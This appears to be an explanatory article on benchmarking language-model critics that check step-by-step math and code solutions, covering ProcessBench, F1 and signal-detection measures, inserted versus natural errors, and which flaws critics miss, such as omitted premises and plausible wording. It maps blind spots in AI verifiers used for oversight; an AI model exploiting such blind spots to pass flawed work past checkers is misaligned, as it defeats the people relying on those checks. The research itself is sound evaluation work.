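# How well reasoning-model critics catch plausible, fluent errors in step-by-step solutions

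## What a critic is asked to do and how its mistakes are counted

A language model that solves a mathematical problem usually writes out a series of steps, and any of them can be wrong. A critic is a language model that judges whether such a solution, or a single step in it, is correct. Automated checking pipelines already use critics, with one model reporting errors and another repairing them. Researchers also hope that critics will help people supervise AI systems whose output is too difficult for most people to check. With that aim, *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 worked solutions in which human experts marked the first error, if there was one. Its format has become a common way of testing critics.

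A critic can accept a flawed solution, which leaves the error in the work, or reject a sound one, which leads to needless repairs. It can easily make fewer mistakes of one kind by making more of the other, so any useful measure has to count the two separately.

### Critics that reason and models that score

The simplest critic is a general-purpose language model prompted to go through the solution and report the first error. A reasoning-model critic is trained to write a long chain of thought before giving its verdict. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual format, in which the model writes its reasoning between two special markers and gives its answer after the second.

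Some recent models can run with or without this thinking phase. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, gave two models from Alibaba's Qwen family 465 solutions that experts had found correct in every step. Without thinking, the models wrongly reported an error 18.5% and 23.2% of the time. With thinking, they did so 6.3% and 5.9% of the time and produced roughly eighteen times as much output. The limit on output length also differed between the two runs, so the gap does not isolate the effect of reasoning, but it is large enough that a result for a critic without reasoning should not be treated as a result about reasoning models.

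Ordinary models can also write out a check before they answer, but this doesn't guarantee that they actually check the work. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined failures of one such critic, Qwen3-8B, and found that it often repeated a faulty line instead of recalculating it. In one case, it accepted a line that simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59.

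A process reward model scores each step, often without any written reasoning, and its users set a threshold to turn the scores into a verdict. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) counts the first step that scores below 0.5 as the error, and a solution with no such step as correct. The meaning of the scores depends on the training labels. Human annotators can label each step, or developers can estimate how often a solver who continues from a given step reaches the right final answer. That estimate can miss errors, because a solution can contain a faulty step and still reach the right answer. Zheng and colleagues found at least one faulty step in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH.

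### The first wrong step, or −1

The critic receives a problem and a solution whose steps carry the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Take the equation √(x + 7) = x + 1 and this solution:

- Step 0. Square both sides: x + 7 = x² + 2x + 1.
- Step 1. Collect terms and factor: x² + x − 6 = (x − 2)(x + 3) = 0, so x = 2 or x = −3.
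- Step 2. Check x = 2: √9 = 3 and 2 + 1 = 3, so 2 is a solution.
- Step 3. Check x = −3: √4 = 2 but −3 + 1 = −2, so −3 is not a solution.
- Step 4. The only solution is x = 2.

All of this is right, so the critic should return −1. Squaring can create roots that the original equation does not have, but step 3 removes the one it creates here, −3.

One ProcessBench problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A model's solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but step 2 then states that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides are negatives of each other. A critic should therefore return 2, the number of that step. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team, tested the identity with 30°, found that it failed, and returned 2.

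Only the first error counts because the status of later steps is debatable. If a solver computes x = 2 where x should be 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still rest on a wrong number. Zheng and colleagues otherwise define errors broadly, including miscalculations, invalid deductions, misapplied concepts and the omission of a justification that the solution needs. Competent readers can disagree about that last kind. Up to five experts labeled each solution. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only when three experts agreed on its label, and they discarded about 30% of the material. The first three experts agreed on 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that were kept, compared with 80.1% of the correct ones. The labels are therefore more reliable for identifying correct solutions than for locating the first error in flawed ones.

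The least a critic can do with a flawed solution is say that it contains an error. Naming the first wrong step, called localization, is harder. A critic may also name the right step for the wrong reason. In a handshake problem in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), the critic picked step 2, as the human annotators had, but it misunderstood the graph theory and its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. That paper therefore gives credit only if the critic names the right step and supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution. ProcessBench is scored on the step alone, as is Hard2Verify, a later benchmark with problems from recent international competitions. Mazaheri and Mazaheri score only the verdict on whether there is an error. Scores under these different rules are not directly comparable.

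### Two rates and one score

The detection rate is the share of flawed solutions that the critic flags as flawed. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct solutions that it flags as flawed. Neither depends on which step the critic names.

Benchmarks of the ProcessBench type usually report a single number, F1, which is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. If a is the accuracy on flawed solutions and b the accuracy on correct ones, then

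F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The accuracy on correct solutions is simply 100% minus the false-alarm rate. The accuracy on flawed solutions is stricter than the detection rate, since the critic has to name the right step, and a flag on the wrong step earns nothing. (Readers who go to the papers should watch the labels. Zhou and colleagues call the accuracy on correct solutions the "true positive rate", whereas in error detection a positive would normally be a flawed solution.)

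An advantage of the harmonic mean is that it gives an F1 of zero to a critic that always answers −1, which is right about every correct solution and wrong about every flawed one. However, F1 does not show which kind of mistake a critic makes more often. A critic that scores 60% on flawed solutions and 95% on correct ones has an F1 of 2 × 60 × 95 / 155, or about 74%, and so does a critic with the two scores reversed. The first fails to locate the error in 40% of flawed solutions, while the second reports errors in 40% of correct ones.

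Two critics can have nearly the same F1 but make different mistakes. On the ProcessBench problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, the process reward model Skywork-PRM-7B had an F1 of 53.6, and the prompted critic Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, had 53.1. The reward model located more of the errors (43.8% versus 36.7%) but also flagged more of the correct solutions (30.8% versus 4.2%).

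When a critic must locate the error, flagging steps too readily can also lower its accuracy on flawed solutions. Zheng and colleagues first set Skywork-PRM-7B's threshold on grade-school problems, then refitted it for each harder set. On the olympiad problems, refitting raised accuracy on correct solutions from 31.9% to 48.1% and accuracy on flawed ones slightly, from 17.9% to 18.9%. Presumably the original, stricter threshold had often made the model flag a sound step before it reached the wrong one.

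### Sensitivity and criterion

If a critic catches fewer errors when the flawed steps are worded more plausibly, it may have become worse at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, or more reluctant to object to anything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, separates these two possibilities. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) describes the standard account, in which an observer receives some amount of evidence on each trial and answers "yes" when it exceeds a cut-off. For a critic, "yes" means "this solution contains an error". Flawed solutions produce more evidence of error on average than correct ones, but the two distributions overlap, so any cut-off misses some flawed solutions or flags some correct ones, and usually does both.

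Write H for the detection rate and F for the false-alarm rate. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution: z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance, in standard deviations, between the averages of the two distributions. When d′ is zero, the critic cannot distinguish flawed work from correct work. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the averages. A positive c means the critic leans towards accepting solutions, and a negative c means it leans towards objecting.

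| Case | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Only the criterion moves | 80% | 4.3% | 2.56 | 0.44 |
| Sensitivity falls | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

In both of the other cases, the detection rate falls ten points from the starting point. If the false-alarm rate falls to 4.3%, the critic distinguishes flawed from sound work as well as before but requires more evidence before flagging an error. If the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the critic has become worse at telling them apart. In this second case c also rises, to 0.22, even though the critic treats correct solutions as it did before. The flawed solutions now look more like correct ones, which moves the midpoint between the two distributions while the cut-off stays where it was.

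A detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates this with a memory test that shows a participant 25 faces, all from an earlier list. Someone who says "yes" to every face may have an excellent memory or none at all. Similarly, an experiment that presents flawed solutions in confident wording also needs correct solutions in the same wording.

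The false-alarm rate is also inadequate on its own, so Mazaheri and Mazaheri paired every set of correct solutions with a set of flawed ones. With thinking unavailable, Ministral-3-14B detected 96.9% of the flawed solutions, the highest rate of the three critics they tested, but it also flagged 69.1% of the correct ones. This gives a d′ of about 1.4 and a c of about −1.2. Qwen3.6-27B, with thinking off, detected 90.8% of the flawed solutions and flagged 18.5% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.2 and a c of about −0.2. Ministral was therefore much worse at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, and it caught more errors only because it was readier to object. Developers can adjust this readiness, as Zhou and colleagues did by altering a model's internal activations.

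Both measures use the verdict-only detection rate as H, so the accuracy on flawed solutions from a ProcessBench table cannot replace it. The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a prompted critic without long reasoning, accepted all 193 correct grade-school solutions in ProcessBench, so F is 0%. Stanislaw and Todorov describe a common correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of solutions in each group. Zero flags in 193 then becomes 0.5 in 194, and z(F) is −2.80.

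d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and a single pair of rates is not enough to test that assumption. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) used graded confidence scores for three small language models that answered factual questions, and found unequal widths in all 42 conditions. Those models were not critics and did no stepwise mathematics, so the result does not carry over directly. Still, a small shift in d′ alongside a large shift in c is weak evidence that a critic's ability has changed.

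### Where the errors come from

A naturally occurring error is a mistake that a model or person made while trying to solve the problem, like the false cosine identity. An inserted error is one that somebody deliberately added to a correct solution. Phan and colleagues inserted arithmetic slips such as 3 + 4 = 6, but they put them in a model's own reasoning to see whether the model recovered. An adversarial error is an inserted error that somebody selected, or trained a model to produce, because critics miss it.

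Inserting errors into correct solutions lets the experimenter keep the problem and solution fixed while changing only the kind of error or its wording. Naturally occurring errors rarely allow this, because different problems lead to different mistakes. A low detection rate on natural errors may therefore reflect a hard problem as much as a well-disguised error.

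## Inserted errors compared with errors models make on their own

Inserted errors are convenient for experiments, but they may not represent the errors models make on their own. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to PRMBench, a benchmark made by having a language model insert mistakes into correct solutions. They built their own benchmark from unedited solutions. The objection matters in practice if a critic's detection rate on inserted errors does not predict its rate on natural ones.

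### Ways of inserting an error

The cheapest way is to change one symbol. Software testers call the result a mutant. In the earlier example, √(x + 7) = x + 1, step 1 correctly arrived at x² + x − 6 = (x − 2)(x + 3) = 0. Flipping one sign gives:

- Step 1. Collect terms and factor: x² − x − 6 = (x − 2)(x + 3) = 0, so x = 2 or x = −3.

The critic should now return 1. It can easily notice the error by multiplying out the brackets or by collecting the terms in step 0, since both give x² + x − 6, which doesn't match the left-hand side. The flipped sign also doesn't affect the later steps, which still test 2 and −3 and reach the right answer. A solver who had really made this mistake would have gone on to factor the wrong quadratic.

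A language model that rewrites the whole step can avoid the mismatch inside it:

- Step 1. Collect terms and factor: x² − x − 6 = (x − 3)(x + 2) = 0, so x = 3 or x = −2.

This line is consistent with itself, and only a comparison with step 0 exposes the error. How easy the error is to spot also depends on how many later steps the model rewrites. If it leaves steps 2 to 4 unchanged, the roots tested there, 2 and −3, don't match the ones step 1 now gives. If it rewrites those steps too, it tests 3 and −2, finds that neither works (√10 is not 4, and √5 is not −1), and wrongly concludes that the equation has no solution. Every line after step 1 still follows from the line before it.

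An expert can plant a flaw in the logic and leave the algebra alone. Here the expert might keep steps 0 and 1 and replace the checks with this:

- Step 2. Squaring both sides of an equation keeps all of its solutions, so x = 2 and x = −3 both solve the original equation.

The first half of the sentence is true, since every solution of the original equation also solves the squared one. The second half does not follow, because the squared equation can have solutions that the original does not. A critic that only recalculates each line will find nothing wrong.

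A solver might also reach the same wrong quadratic as the sign flip without any inserted error. Expanding (x + 1)² as x² + 1 gives x + 7 = x² + 1 in step 0, and therefore x² − x − 6 = 0 in step 1. The later lines all follow from the wrong expansion, so a critic can catch the error only in step 0. The sign-flipped version, by contrast, contradicts the text before and after it. Natural errors are not always this coherent, but the example shows that the same wrong equation can be easier or harder to detect depending on how it arose.

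Inserting errors also saves much labor. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of human work to label 1,860 steps, whereas anyone who inserts an error already has the label, provided the change made the step wrong. Some changes leave the step correct, such as replacing (x − 2)(x + 3) with (2 − x)(−3 − x), which looks different but is equal.

### A matched test in hardware code

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) compared the two kinds of error directly, though in hardware code rather than mathematics. The critics read short modules in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and judged whether each module met its written specification, but could not run the code. They gave only a verdict on the whole module, with a confidence score and a short reason, so the test measures whether critics detect an error, not whether they can locate it.

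The benchmark contains 114 pairs of modules. The two modules in each pair share a specification, but one is correct and the other has a bug. A critic sees only one module at a time. In 97 pairs, the buggy module is a Qwen2.5-Coder model's failed attempt to implement the specification. Engineers planted the bugs in the other 17. Mahmud simulated every module and kept a pair only if the correct module passed its tests and the buggy one failed.

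Forty-two designs had both a natural bug, written by Qwen2.5-Coder, and a mutant, made by changing a single operator in the correct module. Twelve critics judged all 42 designs with each kind of bug, giving 504 verdicts per kind. They missed the natural bug in 28 verdicts and the mutant in 9. Their false-alarm rate, measured on the same correct modules, was 22% in the run with natural bugs and 21% in the run with mutants.

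Five of the twelve critics reasoned before answering: Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b. The other seven were Claude Haiku 5.5 without thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.3 70B. The required format put the verdict before the explanation, so most of these seven had little chance to work through the code before committing themselves. Adding up Mahmud's results by group gives the following:

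| Critics | Natural bugs missed | Mutants missed | False alarms (natural run, mutant run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five that reasoned | 7 of 210 (3.3%) | 1 of 210 (0.5%) | 11.0%, 8.6% |
| Seven that did not | 21 of 294 (7.1%) | 8 of 294 (2.7%) | 29.9%, 29.3% |
| All twelve | 28 of 504 (5.6%) | 9 of 504 (1.8%) | 22.0%, 20.6% |

Across all twelve critics, the difference in misses is too large to attribute to chance (p < 0.001 on a test that pairs the verdicts by design). Ten of the critics missed more natural bugs than mutants. GPT-4.1 missed one of each, and Gemini 3.8 Flash missed one mutant and no natural bugs.

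The evidence is much weaker for the reasoning-model critics alone. These five critics missed seven errors that models made on their own and one mutant, but three of the seven misses came from o4-mini. The five critics also raised 23 false alarms in one run and 18 in the other on the same correct modules, so their verdicts evidently vary somewhat between runs. The results suggest that reasoning-model critics also find mutants easier to catch, but give little indication of how much easier.

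The critics were better at telling flawed modules from correct ones in the mutant run. If they had only been readier to object, they would also have rejected more of the correct modules, and they did not. Using the pooled rates, d′ is about 2.4 for natural bugs and 2.9 for mutants. The criterion c also moves, from about −0.4 to −0.6, but this is only the side effect, described earlier, of a change in d′.

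These values of d′ are rough because pooling mixes critics with very different cut-offs. Suppose one critic detects 90% of errors with 10% false alarms, and another detects 99% with 41%. Each has a d′ of about 2.6, but their averaged rates give only about 2.3. On Mahmud's 42 designs, false-alarm rates ranged from 2% to 55%, so the pooled figures probably understate what a typical critic can do. Pooling distorts the values for both kinds of bug, so the gap between 2.4 and 2.9 is more informative than either number. Llama 3.3 70B accounts for 9 of the 28 missed natural bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. Without it, the other critics missed natural bugs in 19 of 462 verdicts and mutants in 5 of 462, so the gap does not depend on that one weak critic. The twelve verdicts on each bug are not independent, however, and there were only 42 designs.

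### Why the mutants were easier

Mahmud's explanation, offered as plausible but untested, is that a mutant changes one visible token, while a language model's bug sits inside code that the model generated to look right. The misses on the wider set of 50 mutants loosely fit this explanation. Six of the ten came from swapping the two outcomes of a conditional expression. Both outcomes are still in the code after the swap, and each looks reasonable.

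The two versions differ in more than the bug, however. A mutant is the correct reference module with one operator changed, while the natural bug is in a module that Qwen2.5-Coder wrote from scratch, so the surrounding code differs in style and layout. Most of the reference modules also come from a public benchmark, and Mahmud notes that they may appear in the critics' training data. A critic that has memorized a module could notice a changed operator without working out what the circuit does. A stricter test would also change one operator in a working module from Qwen2.5-Coder. If critics caught that error as easily as they caught the existing mutants, the type of bug would matter more than the code around it.

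Natural bugs also have a drawback, because someone has to confirm that they are bugs. Mahmud began with 120 pairs and found six in which the supposedly faulty module behaved the same as the correct one and failed its tests only because of how the simulator handled timing or initial values. Critics were right to accept these mislabeled modules, but their verdicts were counted as misses and made up 59 of the 118 apparent misses. The six pairs also made most critics appear to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one fine-tuned version of the code-writing model. Mahmud removed them before comparing natural bugs with mutants. Keeping them would have made natural bugs look harder to catch than they are.

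A critic may reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. Mahmud had two language models from different companies read the explanations behind all 1,309 correct detections of bugs in the main set. A third model settled disagreements, and a person checked every explanation the models judged false. About 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse, flagging 74% of the faulty modules but correctly explaining only 41% of them. Detection rates for a critic like this overstate how many bugs it has found, whether the bugs are natural or inserted.

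It is uncertain how far the result carries over to mathematics, because written proofs usually have nothing like the simulator that settles whether hardware code is correct. The design would transfer easily enough. For each problem, the same critics would separately judge a correct solution, that solution with one altered step, and a model's own failed attempt.

### Inserted errors that look more natural than real ones

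One-operator mutants may be easy to catch because they are crude. A language model can write far more convincing mistakes, which can even be more convincing than natural errors. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models to write the kind of faulty solutions that students might submit for 37 introductory programming exercises. Each program had to compile and contain exactly one nontrivial logical error. Two annotators then rated 401 programs without knowing which came from students and which from Claude Sonnet 4.

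On a five-point plausibility scale, which gave higher scores to errors that reflected a single, recognizable misconception, the synthetic errors averaged 4.27 and the real ones 3.78. Keramati and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of mistake in each group. Faulty conditions and boundary errors, such as stopping a loop one item too early, made up 68% of the synthetic bugs but only 37% of the real ones. Student programs more often contained several slips at once or took the wrong approach altogether, and 28% of them fitted none of the named categories, compared with 7% of the synthetic programs.

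The annotators also took 83.7% of the synthetic programs for students' work. That figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not give the matching one for real programs. An annotator who attributed every program to students would have scored 100%. Only one annotator normally rated each program in the main set, so agreement was not measured there.

This study didn't test any critics, so it can't show whether more plausible errors are harder to detect. It does show that errors can look natural without being representative. A benchmark full of neat, isolated misconceptions could be harder than real work, because each error is convincing, or easier, because there is only one clear fault to find. The choice of model also matters. Keramati and colleagues measured how many edits separated the structure of each synthetic program from that of the closest real student program. Under its best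 prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 came within about 16 edits on average, while GPT-5 never got closer than about 81. The distance also grew on the exercises students struggled with most. If something similar holds in mathematics, inserted errors will be least realistic on hard problems, which is where researchers most want to test critics.

One safeguard is to repeat a test done with inserted errors on whatever natural errors are available, but there may be too few to settle the question. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that critics of planned software actions caught more inserted errors when they read longer stretches at once. It also tested this on two samples of natural errors, one of 31 and one of 99. The effect was in the same direction in both samples, but both confidence intervals included zero.

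### Natural errors depend on who makes them

Natural errors vary in how hard they are to find, which complicates comparing them with inserted ones. The difficulty of a set of natural errors depends heavily on which models wrote the solutions.

ProcessBench took its solutions from models that do not reason at length before answering. By late 2025, long-reasoning critics had little trouble telling whether those solutions contained an error. *OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these critics on ProcessBench and on its own OPV-Bench, a set of about 2,200 solutions from stronger models. The table gives F1 scores for majority votes over eight attempts, made without seeing the reference answer. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are reasoning-model critics, DeepSeek-V3 is an ordinary model prompted to critique, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model.

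| Critic | ProcessBench: is there an error? | ProcessBench: which step? | OPV-Bench: is there an error? | OPV-Bench: which step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 94.1 | 79.3 | 73.6 | 64.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (high) | 94.2 | 80.3 | 75.4 | 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 88.4 | 69.8 | 75.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.8 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 66.0 |

(Wu and colleagues describe their F1 as combining precision and recall on the correct solutions, so these scores are not interchangeable with the F1 defined earlier.)

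The two reasoning-model critics score close to the ceiling at detecting errors on ProcessBench, but not at naming the exact step. On OPV-Bench, their detection scores fall by about 19 to 21 points and they lose their advantage over DeepSeek-V3, so long reasoning does not guarantee an advantage on harder material. Wu and colleagues report that the open models they tested had high recall but poor precision on correct solutions, meaning that they accepted most correct solutions but also many flawed ones.

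Wu and colleagues attribute the saturation of ProcessBench to the models that wrote its solutions. They argue that models without long reasoning make more elementary mistakes, while newer reasoning models make subtler ones. This is plausible, but OPV-Bench could also be harder for other reasons. Its solutions are summaries by another model, which removed false starts and kept the main line of argument. The annotation project also concentrated on solutions about which Wu and colleagues' own critic was most uncertain. The errors in OPV-Bench are ones that models made on their own, but if the test set kept some of that selection, they are not a random sample of such errors.

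For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions, all with reasoning switched on. They kept 200 solutions after discarding unsuitable ones, such as those with a few very dense steps. Most of the problems are open-ended, so a critic cannot just compare the last line with a memorized answer. Annotators marked a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake, or used a result without enough justification.

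Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model that writes no reasoning, had an F1 of 78.3 on ProcessBench for naming the first wrong step, but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Critics that reason did better on the same Hard2Verify task: GPT-5 scored 69.7, gpt-oss-120b 60.6, o4-mini 57.6 and DeepSeek-R1 45.4. When they only had to judge whether the whole solution was correct, the same four scored 89.5, 83.7, 81.7 and 72.8. The best critics could usually tell that an olympiad proof had gone wrong, but had more difficulty saying where. Some of the solutions GPT-5 judged were its own, which complicates its result.

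Hard2Verify has harder problems than ProcessBench, solutions written by different models, and a stricter standard of justification, so the drop in critics' scores between the two does not measure how much subtler the errors are. A critic may fail on Hard2Verify because it cannot follow the mathematics, in which case it might also miss a crude inserted error.

According to Pandit and colleagues, the weaker critics failed by marking nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length, was an extreme case. Its average accuracy over flawed and correct solutions was 52.4%, and the harmonic mean of the same two accuracies was 21.3%. These figures imply accuracies of about 93% and 12%, and given the general pattern, the 12% must be for flawed solutions. Yet in Mahmud's hardware test, GPT-4.1 missed only 2 of 114 bugs and rejected more than half of the correct modules. The two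 tests differed in subject matter and in instructions; Mahmud's prompt warned critics not to assume that code was right merely because its syntax was valid. A critic's bias towards accepting or rejecting on one set of natural errors is therefore a poor guide to its bias on another.

This also limits what we can conclude from the gap between 28 and 9 misses. The natural bugs in that test came from Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of models that do not reason at length. Bugs from a stronger code-writing model might be harder to catch, which would widen the gap, while inserting bugs more carefully might close it. No fixed ratio converts the detection rate for inserted errors into the rate for natural ones.

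### Finding an error and recovering from one

Experiments that insert errors into a model's own reasoning, like that of Phan and colleagues, test recovery, which is easy to confuse with criticism. A model can recover without identifying the mistake, for instance by recalculating the same quantity later or reaching the answer another way. It can also detect the mistake but fail to fix it. A recovery rate therefore cannot be used as a detection rate, and these experiments provide no equivalent of a false-alarm rate unless they also measure how often the model abandons sound reasoning.

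Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) found in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that models often wrote proofs containing a faulty inference that they could recognize and reject when they saw the same inference on its own. They used *ProofGrid*, a set of tests in which models write and check proofs in a very simple logical notation. A program finds the first substantive error in each proof that a model writes, tolerating small departures from the required format. The 24 models tested include both reasoning and ordinary ones.

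The faulty inference is the same in both cases, so its difficulty cannot explain the different outcomes. Writing a proof requires the model to plan and keep track of many steps at once, while judging one inference does not. A critic reading a full solution falls between the two because it has to follow the argument but not invent it. If it fails to flag a step, it might still reject that step in isolation. Testing the critic on the step both alone and within the full solution would help distinguish errors that are inherently hard to detect from those that the surrounding text obscures.

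Formal notation also removes one of the main reasons for inserting errors. When a program can locate the first mistake, researchers can collect many natural errors without paying experts to label them or arguing over what counts as a missing justification. Experiments on ordinary mathematical prose still rely heavily on inserted errors because prose has no such checker.

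## Which inserted errors are hard to see

A critic that easily catches a flipped sign may still overlook a missing condition. One way to rank inserted errors by subtlety is by what the critic has to do to find them. Some require only recalculating a single line, some require comparing a line with a much earlier one or with the problem itself, and some require noticing that the argument is missing something it needs.

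The equation √(x + 7) = x + 1 allows all of these. The one-symbol sign flip in the previous section needed only recalculation, because the quadratic no longer matched its own factors. For an error that needs a comparison, suppose the solution tests the second root like this:

- Step 3. Check x = −3: √4 = 2 and −(−3) − 1 = 2, so −3 is a solution.

The arithmetic is right, but the right-hand side of the equation is x + 1, not −x − 1. A critic will catch the error only if it checks the solution against the problem.

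Now keep steps 0 and 1 of the correct solution, which arrive at x = 2 or x = −3, but leave out the checks and report both roots:

- Step 2. The solutions are x = 2 and x = −3.

Recalculating each line doesn't reveal the error. To reject step 2, the critic has to either notice that the solution never checked for the extra roots that squaring can create, or substitute −3 into the equation, which no line of the solution prompts it to do.

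How hard an error is to find is separate from whether it changes the answer. The sign flip was easy to find and didn't change the answer, while the missing check is harder to find and makes the answer wrong. The same omission can also be harmless. Squaring √(3x − 2) = x gives x² − 3x + 2 = 0, whose roots, 1 and 2, both satisfy the original equation, so a solution that skips the check has the same gap in its argument but still gets the right answer. A critic that judges solutions by their answers would catch the omission in the first problem and miss it in the second.

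### Scores by kind of error

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with separate scores for different kinds of flaw. Song and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions with human labels on each step, and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include flaws, using a different prompt for each kind. The benchmark has 6,216 problems, with solutions that average 13 steps, about two of them flawed. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and approved more than 92% of the changes, so a small share of the labels is probably wrong.

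Critics label every step, not just the first wrong one. The table gives scores for three reasoning-model critics and for people.

| Category | Flaw in the solution | DeepSeek-R1 | o1-mini | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-redundancy | An unnecessary step | 63.0 | 65.6 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| Non-circular logic | Reasoning that loops back on itself | 62.7 | 63.7 | 63.8 | 81.7 |
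| Empirical soundness | A statement that contradicts known facts | 68.2 | 74.5 | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Step consistency | Two steps that contradict each other | 68.5 | 67.7 | 71.3 | 85.0 |
| Domain consistency | A rule that does not apply in this case | 73.5 | 73.8 | 71.0 | 81.3 |
| Confidence invariance | A false statement in very confident wording | 75.4 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 86.1 |
| Prerequisite sensitivity | A missing condition or premise | 63.3 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 81.6 |
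| Deception resistance | A subtly false statement that looks right | 68.0 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 82.1 |
| Multi-solution consistency | None (a correct solution by another route) | 100 | 100 | 99.8 | 96.2 |

Each score combines an F1 for correct steps with an F1 for wrong ones, and random guessing gives about 50. A model can therefore get a respectable score while detecting errors poorly. In *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Pisano and Navigli (2026) report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a process reward model, scored 65.5 overall, with an F1 of 91.5 on correct steps but only 39.4 on wrong ones.

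The three reasoning models had more trouble with missing premises than with any other kind of false or unsupported step. They scored 10 to 12 points lower on missing premises than on misapplied rules, though people found the two about equally easy. o1-mini and Gemini also scored lower on deceptive statements than on plainly false ones, by 10 and 7 points, but DeepSeek-R1 did not. o1-mini and Gemini scored about the same when errors were worded confidently, and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher. But GPT-4o wrote a different error for each category, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording.

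Some categories don't test error detection in the usual sense. An unnecessary step can be true, and a critic that accepts a true step has not missed a mistake. The multi-solution category contains no errors, so a critic that accepts everything gets a perfect score. A small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 100 in this category and 52.6 overall, which is close to chance. The full DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also got perfect scores in it, but Song and colleagues tested these two on only 394 problems to save money. The sample kept the original proportions, so only about ten of the problems can have come from this category.

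Reasoning did not obviously help. Gemini 2.0 Thinking accepted 89.0% of correct steps and rejected 49.8% of wrong ones, while GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, accepted 82.9% and rejected 58.2%. If we treat each step as a separate trial, d′ is about 1.2 for both models, so they distinguished wrong steps from correct ones about equally well. The criterion c is about 0.6 for Gemini and 0.4 for GPT-4o, which means the reasoning model was mainly more reluctant to reject a step. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and Pisano and Navigli's more recent PRMBench scores are all for process reward models, so the table is a better guide to which errors are hard than to how well current critics perform.

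### Noticing what is missing

Omissions were also the hardest errors to see in an experiment outside mathematics. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used 400 short scenarios, each with an image and a moral judgment to make. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step justifications, which another model and two annotators checked for flaws. Park and colleagues then left some justifications intact and edited the others to omit a needed premise, introduce a contradiction or add an invented detail. They also varied how confident the wording was.

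Eight hundred online workers each read one justification and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They flagged 39.4% of the omissions, 69.0% of the contradictions and 66.3% of the inventions, compared with 15.5% of the intact justifications. This gives a d′ of about 0.7 for omissions, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for inventions.

Six models that can read images showed the same pattern, detecting 30–68% of omissions, 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of inventions. The six include Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, and small models without long reasoning such as Molmo-7B-D, so these ranges don't describe reasoning-model critics in particular. Repeating the check helped little: when Park and colleagues ran it five times on 50 justifications of each kind, every run caught every contradiction, but 58% of the omissions went undetected in all five runs.

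The wording of the prompt mattered much more. Park and colleagues compared a generic prompt, one based on their list of error types, and one that targeted omissions. The last two columns are calculated from their rates.

| Prompt | Omissions detected | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 31% | 20% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Based on the error types | 79% | 20% | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Targeted at omissions | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 |

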